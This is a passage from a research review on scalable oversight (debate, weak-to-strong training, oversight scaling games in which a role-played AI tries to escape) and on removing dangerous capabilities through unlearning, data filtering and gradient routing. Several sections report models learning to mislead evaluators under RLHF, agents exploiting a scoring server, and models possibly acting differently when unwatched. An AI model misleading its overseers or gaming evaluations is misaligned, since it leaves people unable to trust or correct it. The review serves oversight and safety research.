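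Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tasks by adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of the methods they tried worked consistently on all three kinds of task.

Students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, tracing the main limits on the student to the weak model's errors on new examples, the weak model's poor calibration (a mismatch between confidence and accuracy), and training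 the student too long on weak labels.

The PGR formula does not include the large model's performance before fine-tuning, which would correspond to the model-alone arm. Burns and colleagues found that on many tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them on correct labels. A high PGR for the strongest models may therefore partly reflect skills that are easy to draw out without the weak supervisor.

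They also give two reasons their results may be too optimistic about supervising superhuman models. Such models will probably be good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than current models copy the mistakes of smaller models. The pretraining data also contained examples of people doing tasks like these well. There may be no such examples of superhuman skills, which could make those skills harder to draw out.

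Burns and colleagues regard their approach as complementary to methods that help the evaluator. For instance, researchers could use critique or debate to improve people's labels, then train a larger model on them. To interpret the result, they would need the experts' score and the score of the same model trained on correct labels. If the model trained on the improved labels matched the one trained on correct labels but fell short of the experts, better supervision would be unlikely to close the gap.

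## What weaker evaluators achieve, and what the results can show

Much of the evidence on helping weaker evaluators comes from debate, in which two copies of a model argue before the evaluator. A false claim should be easier to spot when an equally capable opponent attacks it. Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the evaluator decides whether to believe it.

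### Debate and consultancy

Michael and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found an advantage for debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which varied the strength of the arguing models. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of that study, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

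This happened because the consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose judges agree with a weak consultant 60% of the time when it argues for the right answer and 40% of the time when it argues for the wrong one. The judges are then correct in 60% of cases. If a stronger consultant raises those rates to 80% and 70%, the judges are correct in only 55%. A consultant that chose its own side would be right more often, so consultancy with assigned sides is an easy baseline to beat.

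The judges in these studies lacked information as well as skill. The questions were about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't, so a debater could help by quoting the decisive passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage too. Part of the early success therefore came from debaters retrieving evidence, which wouldn't help a judge who has all the evidence but can't understand it.

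Kenton and colleagues (2024) moved to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, with weak models as judges, and found smaller gains. They also tried open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own side, and found that a similar form of debate had no consistent overall advantage over it. Debate improved accuracy when the supervised model was wrong and reduced it when the model was right, so its value depends on how often the model errs. If debate added 10 points of accuracy when the model was wrong and removed 5 when it was right, it would raise overall accuracy only if the model was wrong more than a third of the time.

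Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages that debate had in the early studies. Their judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model has to defend an answer it would reject. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic (the same model) decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition, open consultancy, has no critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a program can check.

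The measure is macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. If 74% of solutions are correct, such a judge has 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater and judge (%) | Gain from debate (macro-F1 points) | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own check, consultancy and debate (%) |
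|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7, 65.2 | 14.0 | 99, 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5, 12.5 | 14.0 | 88, 91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5, 28.8 | 15.7 | 100, 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7, 59.0 | 1.4 (not significant) | 82, 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2, 52.0 | −0.2 (not significant) | 67, 53 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions. This is valuable for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it. However, the size of the gain depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing was 7.3 points, and the team did not repeat the logic tests with that prompt.

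Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate didn't help. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and because both conditions were absent from the same pairings, the data can't show whether each is necessary.

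The judges that benefited also ended up within three points of the critic's own score, which a judge could match by copying the critic. The written checks suggest that the judges did more than copy, but the rates in the table cover only correct verdicts, and a judge can write a check after settling on a verdict. If the critic is honest and more accurate than the judge, a developer could use its verdicts directly. A developer needs the judge when the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment gave the critic no reason to mislead.

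Each pairing also came from a single company, so the judge and the model it supervised may have had the same blind spots. Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges share errors with the models they supervise. Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions and the judge on 40%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 12% of questions, and the judge catches 18 of every 30 model errors. If both are wrong on 24%, the judge catches only 6 of every 30, although its accuracy hasn't changed. Researchers who use AI judges should therefore report the overlap in errors as well as the judge's accuracy, and include a judge from another model family.

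### Critiques and research help

Most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiment came from the critic's first message. Removing the later speeches changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairings where debate helped. In the coding tests, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit, so an independent check seems more useful than more argument. Earlier work found that model-written critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invent problems.

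Recchia and colleagues' studies of people give less reason for optimism. In the first, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions with help from a model that was wrong on one of the four. Half the participants first read model-written arguments for both options. The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without, compared with 75% for the model alone. They did help when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

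The cases that matter for oversight are those where the model's answer was wrong. There were 192 of these, one per participant, and participants answered 72 (38%) correctly. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer by combining what they learned from different questions. Questioning therefore clearly worked in about a fifth of the 192 cases, against a model that was not trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive or consistently mistaken model could give wrong answers that don't contradict each other.

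The second study gave people much more time and access to the web. 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to help, so better suggestions might have worked.

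People became more confident in the model's answer as they did their research, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in a group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Participants may have counted any confirmed detail in the model's reasoning as support for its conclusion. Ten other people who did the research without seeing the model's answer also scored 73% on average, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study. That group was small and not randomly assigned, so this is only weak evidence that seeing the model's answer held people back.

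Deference could become a bigger problem once developers train a model on evaluators' approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that such training can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. Studies with a fixed model can't detect this. To test for it, researchers would have to train the model on the evaluators' judgements and then measure how often the evaluators accept wrong answers to new questions.

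### Breaking a task into parts

In Zhou and colleagues' website experiment, answering a series of small choices gave users documents that met a larger share of their requirements.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

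The paper's headline improvement of 54% compares the method with free conversation on Gemini, where conversation did worse than asking no questions. The gains over the better baseline for each model are 33% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude. No experts used the system, so the paper has no expert score to support its description of the documents as "expert-level", and even the best documents missed a third of the requirements.

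Like the simulated users, one human non-expert who tried ten cases got better documents with more questions. Both kinds of user had been told what the website should do, so the experiment shows that making small choices helps people convey what they want. It doesn't test whether they can recognise a mistake in work they don't understand, which is the harder part of oversight.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions, and in one version they rewarded it only for getting fewer "don't care" replies. The average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536, but on the three document sections left out of training it fell from 0.500 to 0.487. When GPT-5 wrote the document, the score on those sections rose slightly, so the evidence is mixed on whether this kind of approval leads to better work beyond what the model was trained on.

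Some tasks need several kinds of expertise, so no single expert can check the whole answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking each specialist only about their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't heart disease. If enough specialists rule out wrong options, researchers can estimate how often a model is right without knowing most of the answers.

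For a question with $K$ options, a randomly chosen specialist says whether the option in their field is correct. If they rule it out, the researchers record whether the model avoided that option. A model that gives the right answer always avoids it. One that gives a wrong answer avoids it with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$, because the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If the model avoids the excluded option in a share $q$ of cases, its estimated accuracy is

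$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options and $q = 0.9$, the estimate is $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 0.7$.

A label that rules out one option gives less information than one that names the right answer, so the method needs more labels. Matching the precision of $n$ ordinary labels takes $n\,(1 + (K-2)/A)$ of the rule-out labels, where $K$ is the number of options and $A$ is the model's true accuracy. That is about four times as many for four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many for 16 options and 20% accuracy. The last case is close to one of the team's own tests, which asked a model to identify a company's industry from its financial report. On the original set of 496 reports, the estimated accuracy was 11% with rule-out labels and 19% with fewer ordinary ones. On medical abstracts, with five kinds of disease and much more data, the two estimates were 69% and 70%.

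These tests confirm the method's mathematics but not how it works with human specialists, because Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from known answers. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If they wrongly rule out the correct answer in 5% of the recorded cases, $q$ falls from 0.90 to 0.87 in the four-option example, and the estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 61%.

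Wrong labels affect the other designs too. Debate transcripts led Elasky and colleagues to find mismatches between problem descriptions and tests in BigCodeBench, a standard coding benchmark. On yes-or-no questions where 10% of the labels are wrong at random, an oversight method that truly raises accuracy from 70% to 80% appears to raise it from 66% to 74%. The effect is worse when experts and the model make the same mistake, because a correct evaluator then loses points for disagreeing with both. Researchers can limit this by having a second expert review the questions where the evaluator's answer differs from the label, along with a sample where they match.

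### When the model outgrows its supervisor

All of these experiments use a limited range of gaps between evaluator and model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how success changes as the gap widens. They had many pairs of models play four games, with one model as the supervisor and the other trying to defeat it, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings work as in chess:

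$$P(\text{supervisor wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{supervisor}})/400}}$$

A supervisor with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. The researchers then related these ratings to general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better.

| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success with a 400-point gap in general ability |
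|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one player who is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a role-played AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge could win 50% of debates by guessing, which helps make debate look far better than the rest. As debaters became more capable, judges did no worse, and more capable judges did better. Engels and colleagues consider this promising. Recchia and colleagues object that the questions did not get harder, so the better judges may just have known more of the answers. This objection is strong, because judges who knew more of the answers would show the same improvement without a debate.

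In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their programs worked, not because the faults in them were harder to spot. In Wargames, more capable models were no better at escaping, so the overseers' low success rate seems to reflect a game that favours escape. The researchers prompted the models to deceive rather than training them to, which may make the results too optimistic.

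The figures in the table already allow for a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Each step is easier than supervising the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final model is 500 points more capable than the first supervisor, each point of ability adds one point to the game rating in both roles, and supervisors have a 200-point advantage over equally capable opponents. Direct supervision leaves the supervisor 300 points behind and succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each supervisor is 50 points behind, and the chance that both steps succeed is $0.43^2$, or 18%. With three steps, the chance of success falls to 16%. A chain helps only a little in this case, and the calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent.

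### Weak-to-strong results in 2026

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* measures the performance gap recovered (PGR) when a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's labels. Two researchers spent seven days refining existing methods for training a model with 4 billion parameters on the labels of one with 0.5 billion, and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

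This number is weaker evidence about supervision than it seems. The agents could repeatedly submit their ideas to a server that scored them, and calculating a PGR requires correct labels. Their search for a method therefore relied on feedback from correct labels, which would not exist for a task nobody can check. Anthropic reports that the agents also exploited the scoring in ways the team had not anticipated, and it limits its claim to problems whose outcomes can be graded. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then "vanished in production".

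Human preferences gave some of the worst results in Burns and colleagues' original experiments, and they remain difficult. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on preference labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, accounting for the weak model's confidence in each label. On questions about academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, this raised the average score from 55.8% to 56.6%. The paper reports this as a 1.4% improvement, which is the relative gain; the absolute gain is 0.8 percentage points. Another model did the scoring, so the result also depends on how well its scores match people's preferences.

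Other methods try to select among the weak model's labels or replace them with another kind of supervision. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak model's internal states to predict which of its labels are correct, and keeps only those. Each trained student then becomes the next teacher. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model comments on the strong model's answers instead of labelling them. The strong model then learns to give the answers it would have given with the comments, but without seeing them. The weak model doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself, but its comments must not be misleading.

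More weak labels don't always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more eventually eliminated the student's advantage over its teacher, even when the student was much more capable. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that students start to copy their supervisors' mistakes.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) mathematically formalizes the idea that the student surpasses its teacher by drawing on pretraining. If real models work this way, success on familiar tasks is weak evidence of success on tasks where the model has learned something false.

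### From tasks experts can check to tasks nobody can

Oversight matters most on tasks where nobody knows the right answer, such as judging whether a long research plan will work. Researchers can't score an oversight method on these tasks, so they couldn't measure whether it had failed. Success on checkable tasks might not carry over, because developers can notice and correct errors during training only on tasks they can check. A capable model might also behave differently when it could tell that nobody was able to catch it.

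One response is to measure how well a method works as the gap between evaluator and model grows. If it keeps working, there is some reason to expect it to work slightly beyond the largest gap tested. But the curve that Engels and colleagues fit has flat sections at both ends, where more ability makes no difference to performance. A trend measured on the sloping part would not show where the supervisor's performance levels off.

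Evaluators might also learn from easier questions how to judge harder ones. This depends on answers being easier to check than to produce. Elasky and colleagues' data support that to some extent, since models that solved 60–74% of problems judged solutions correctly 76–91% of the time. A judge that accepted every solution would have scored only 60–74%, so the difference reflects skill at checking. But Recchia and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues (2025) in which models often failed to find the flaw in a subtly wrong program, even when they could write a correct one. An overseer of a more capable model would most need to find such subtle flaws.

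Defenders of debate and decomposition reply that nobody has to check the whole answer if people can check the parts that matter. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could turn a vague judgement about an experiment into specific objections, such as a hidden confound, but say they haven't tested this. This argument is weakest when the parts are sound but fit together wrongly, or when the critic leaves out the important objection. Yin and colleagues accept that their method fails once no specialist can reliably rule anything out.

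Theorists have tried to avoid extrapolation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) designed forms of debate in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. Later work tries to deal with arguments that are persuasive but too tangled for the judge to evaluate. If the assumptions behind these designs hold, a limited judge is enough, even when nobody can check the answer independently. Researchers still have to test whether training produces debaters that meet those assumptions, and so far they can do this only on tasks with known answers.

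A more direct test would use tasks that nobody can check at the time but that later events will settle. Evaluators could judge a model's predictions about experiments that haven't been run, and researchers could score those judgements once the results are in. The model would have no answer key to learn from, and the experts couldn't shape the method around answers they already knew. This test would leave out questions that never get settled, including whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones.

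## Methods for removing a specific capability

When nobody can reliably supervise how people use a dangerous skill, a developer may prefer a model that lacks it. To remove the skill, the developer must first specify what the model should lose and what it should keep. This is difficult because the same knowledge of viruses helps people make both vaccines and weapons.

### What to lose and what to keep

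Researchers usually specify what to remove with two collections of text, a forget set of examples of what the model should lose and a retain set of examples of what it should keep. In privacy work, the two sets together make up the training data, and the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) uses a looser definition that suits dangerous skills better. Its sets only illustrate the skills and need not come from the model's training data, so a removal method has to generalise from the examples to the rest of the subject.

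Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. General biology is safe and worth keeping. Instructions for making a weapon are the most dangerous, but a public test can't include them. The middle level is expert knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, such as how to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence. The benchmark tests this level with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. If a model loses the middle level, it should lose the most dangerous knowledge too.

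They had some evidence for this. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after removal. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they weren't sure that the gain in safety would justify the damage to general abilities.

Knowing a subject is also different from being able to use that knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed text about medicine from the training data to produce small models that knew biology but not medicine. They point out that some text may improve a model's medical ability without mentioning medicine, and a filter for medical content would miss it.

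### Changing a trained model

The simplest way to make a trained model lose something is to reverse ordinary training on the forget set. Gradient ascent changes the weights to make the forget text less likely. Because this alone would soon ruin the model, researchers combine it with ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

Both terms measure prediction error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token. The forget term has no stopping point. Lowering the probability of a correct token from 1% to 0.01% adds 4.6 to its error, although the model would already hardly ever have written that token. Training can therefore keep damaging the model for little benefit. MaxEnt, another method that Lee and colleagues tested, avoids this by training the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens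 on forget text, and its forget term is zero once the model does so.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), also from 2024, changes the model's activations instead of its output. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU first draws a random direction $u$ of length one and keeps it fixed. It then fine-tunes the model with two terms, where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer and $h_0$ is the activation of the original model on the same text:

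$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\|^2}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\|^2}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless point, so that later layers can't extract useful information from them. The retain term keeps activations on other text close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Suppose a sentence about a virus has the activation $(3, 1)$, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$. The target is $cu = (6, 8)$, so the forget term starts at $9 + 49 = 58$. The retain term starts at zero because the model hasn't changed yet. If the activation for a harmless sentence later drifts by $(0.1, -0.2)$, the retain term becomes 0.05, which an $\alpha$ of 100 scales to a penalty of 5.

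The coefficient $c$ sets the size of the shift. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant, AdapRMU, that adjusts $c$ to the norm of the forget text's activations. This is sensible because the same $c$ could be a large change at one layer and a small one at another.

Later work credits RMU to Li and colleagues, but one version of their paper describes a close relative called CUT. Its target is the original activation plus a multiple of a "novice" direction. To find that direction, they subtract the activation for "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic from the activation for "You are a novice at" the same topic. The retain term is the same. These are CUT's results, in percent, where guessing scores 25:

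| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

General knowledge dropped only slightly, but the loss was larger in subjects close to the target. Zephyr retained its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security. The retain set partly explains this. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but the method worked better with general Wikipedia text, which was less likely to reteach the model the forgotten material. Training therefore did little to preserve knowledge of harmless virology.

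*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods of this kind for disturbing activations without regard to which features are affected. If a harmless and a hazardous fact about viruses share features, disturbing those features damages the model's knowledge of both. The paper proposes disturbing activations more selectively, which requires distinguishing the shared features from the hazardous ones.

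### Filtering the training data

A developer who controls pretraining can try to keep the model from learning the skill at all, usually by running a classifier over the training documents and discarding those it flags. It is hard to catch nearly all the hazardous documents without discarding too many harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a hazardous-biology classifier by O'Brien and colleagues that caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. It removed more than 8% of the training data. If the 44% applies to the volume of text, the classifier discarded harmless text amounting to more than 4% of the training set.

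Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens, so that a web page about farming can lose a sentence on food poisoning and keep the rest. They compare two ways of doing this:

- With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training ignores its errors in predicting them.
- With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it.

Loss masking leaves sentences intact, which helps the model learn from the words around a medical term. But the model may still learn something about the term itself, which stays in the input. Removing the term prevents this but breaks the sentence.

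Labelling tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and selected 600 of its features that Claude had described as medical. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually strong on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any of the features was active, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count as medical. Running the autoencoder over the full training set would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

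Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to remove medical knowledge, either by token or by whole document. At 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced biology capability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical capability. At 1.8 billion, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, with a slight loss in biology and none in other sciences.

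When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, the document-filtered model unexpectedly refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained with token removal learned the distinction better than the unfiltered one did. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because it only had to recognise words it had rarely or never seen. This advantage may not help a developer who wants a model to refuse some medical questions and answer others, since the filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another.

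### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Gradient routing lets the model train on the hazardous text but controls which weights learn from it, so the developer can delete those weights afterwards. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons, directed most of the learning from stories that mentioned forests or trees to those neurons, and then deleted them. A short round of training on the other stories repaired the damage. They also ran the method on a 0.7-billion-parameter model.

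In another gradient routing experiment, researchers directed learning from the single token "California" to one number in the residual stream. That number also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words. They call this absorption, and it is the main argument for routing over filtering the training data. If the reserved weights also store what the model learns from related text that was not routed, they may store what it learns from hazardous text that the labels missed.

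Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the forget material. In their largest model, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units.
2. Sort the training text into three groups: text that is clearly forget material, text that is clearly retain material, and everything else.
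3. On forget text, run the whole model and compute all the gradients, then set the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learn from this text.
4. On retain text, switch off the reserved weights, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
5. On the remaining text, train all the weights normally.
6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients as they passed back through the activations. This changed the gradients that reached other layers and let some weights outside the reserved part learn from forget text. Setting the gradients to zero only after computing them avoids both problems.

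### What labelling errors do

Shilov and colleagues first tested the method on data for which they knew every correct label. They translated a collection of English children's stories into Spanish, trained models with up to 64 million parameters on both versions, and tried to remove the models' ability to use Spanish. To simulate a classifier that misses some Spanish stories, they moved a chosen share of them into the unlabelled group.

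Filtering became much less effective when even a few Spanish stories slipped through, while selective masking held up better. To measure how much Spanish reached the rest of the model, they asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need in order to predict Spanish equally well. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the answer was 965,000. The leakage was therefore

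$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but Spanish is an unusually easy target because many of its tokens never appear in English stories, whereas hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with harmless biology.

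A test on the finished 64-million-parameter model also gave some support to the idea of absorption. When Shilov and colleagues gave the model Spanish text without masks, the gradients mostly affected the reserved weights. However, the gradients on the unreserved weights were almost as strong for Spanish as for English, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little leaked.

With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, selective masking removed almost as much Spanish as a perfect filter would have, but it also weakened the model's English, which ended up only about as good as the filtered model's was after 80% of its training. Across a wide range of simulated classifiers, masking usually left the model worse at English than filtering did, but it removed more Spanish unless the classifier caught every Spanish story. Its advantage in removing Spanish was largest when the classifier caught 40–80% of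 the Spanish stories.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the labeling errors came from a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's own topic labels. Because an article on medicine can contain a lot of biology, they compared a weak filter that removed only biology articles with a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text equally well, so a higher number means a greater loss of capability.

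| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models spent the saved training steps on other articles and so learned more general knowledge than the unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that masking removes more biology than either filter for the same loss of other knowledge. In the table, masking reduced the model's biology to what it would have learned with 1% of the compute, compared with about 5% for the weak filter, but the weak filter did far less damage to related subjects. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering might be good enough in this setting, but argue that frontier models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that escape a filter. Experiments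 on models of this size can't test that claim.

Rathi and Radford studied the same problem for filters by randomly flipping their classifier's labels. When the labels were fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold helped, because an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest. The lower threshold also made the models worse at everything else. A large enough model can still learn what it needs from the remaining text, so the developer has to make up the difference with more compute.

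### Several variants from one training run

Hospitals and security firms may have good reasons to use skills that the public version of a model lacks. In principle, gradient routing can provide both versions, since the developer can keep a copy with the reserved weights intact. But in the Wikipedia experiment, even the intact copy was poor at biology, as if it had lost 85% of its training compute. Looser masking reduced this loss to 30%, but it also made deletion less effective, lowering the loss after deletion from 99% to 88%.

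Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. Each feed-forward layer has a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject, and the layer's output is the sum of the active parts:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

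Here $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, for example, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module but updates the core and other shared weights only with a set probability, 50% in the main experiment. A higher probability makes the full model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the model when the module is off. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without one.

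The GRAM experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had its own module, giving five basic variants, one with no module and four with one module each. Filtering the training data would take five training runs to produce these variants, while GRAM needs one and came close to the filtered models on every measure. In principle, the four modules allow $2^4 = 16$ combinations, and turning on all four did not make the model worse at virology.

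A simpler method did about as well as GRAM on the basic variants. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained a small add-on for each subject. This method had two disadvantages compared with GRAM. The add-ons interfered with one another when several were on, and they gave no protection against missing labels. When half the training data had no labels, add-on and filtered models meant to lack a given subject still predicted its text as well as an unfiltered model that was 85% of the way through training. GRAM models predicted it as well as an unfiltered model that was 60% of the way through.

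Even 60% is a lot for a subject the model should have lost. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models get better at specialist text mainly by getting better at language in general, and none of the methods here removes that general ability. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew to 5 billion parameters, which supports this explanation. But they trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's virology result at 5 billion was off the trend, which they attribute to poorly chosen settings. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

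### Distilling a treated model

Unlearning methods such as RMU may stop a model from showing a skill without removing it from the weights. Lee and colleagues address this by distillation, in which they train a randomly initialized model (the student) to reproduce the treated model's (the teacher's) next-token probabilities. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it shouldn't acquire a skill that the teacher stores but doesn't show. In their tests, further training restored the skill much more slowly in the student than in the teacher.

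The result of distillation depends on how good the teacher model is. One test compared two methods for removing multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. MaxEnt left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, while RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%. Distillation worked less well after RMU.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the treated model and then repairing it by distillation:

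$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{treated}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights and $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the treated model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is completely random. More damage removes the skill more thoroughly but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the process took 60–80% of the compute of retraining on perfectly filtered data and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

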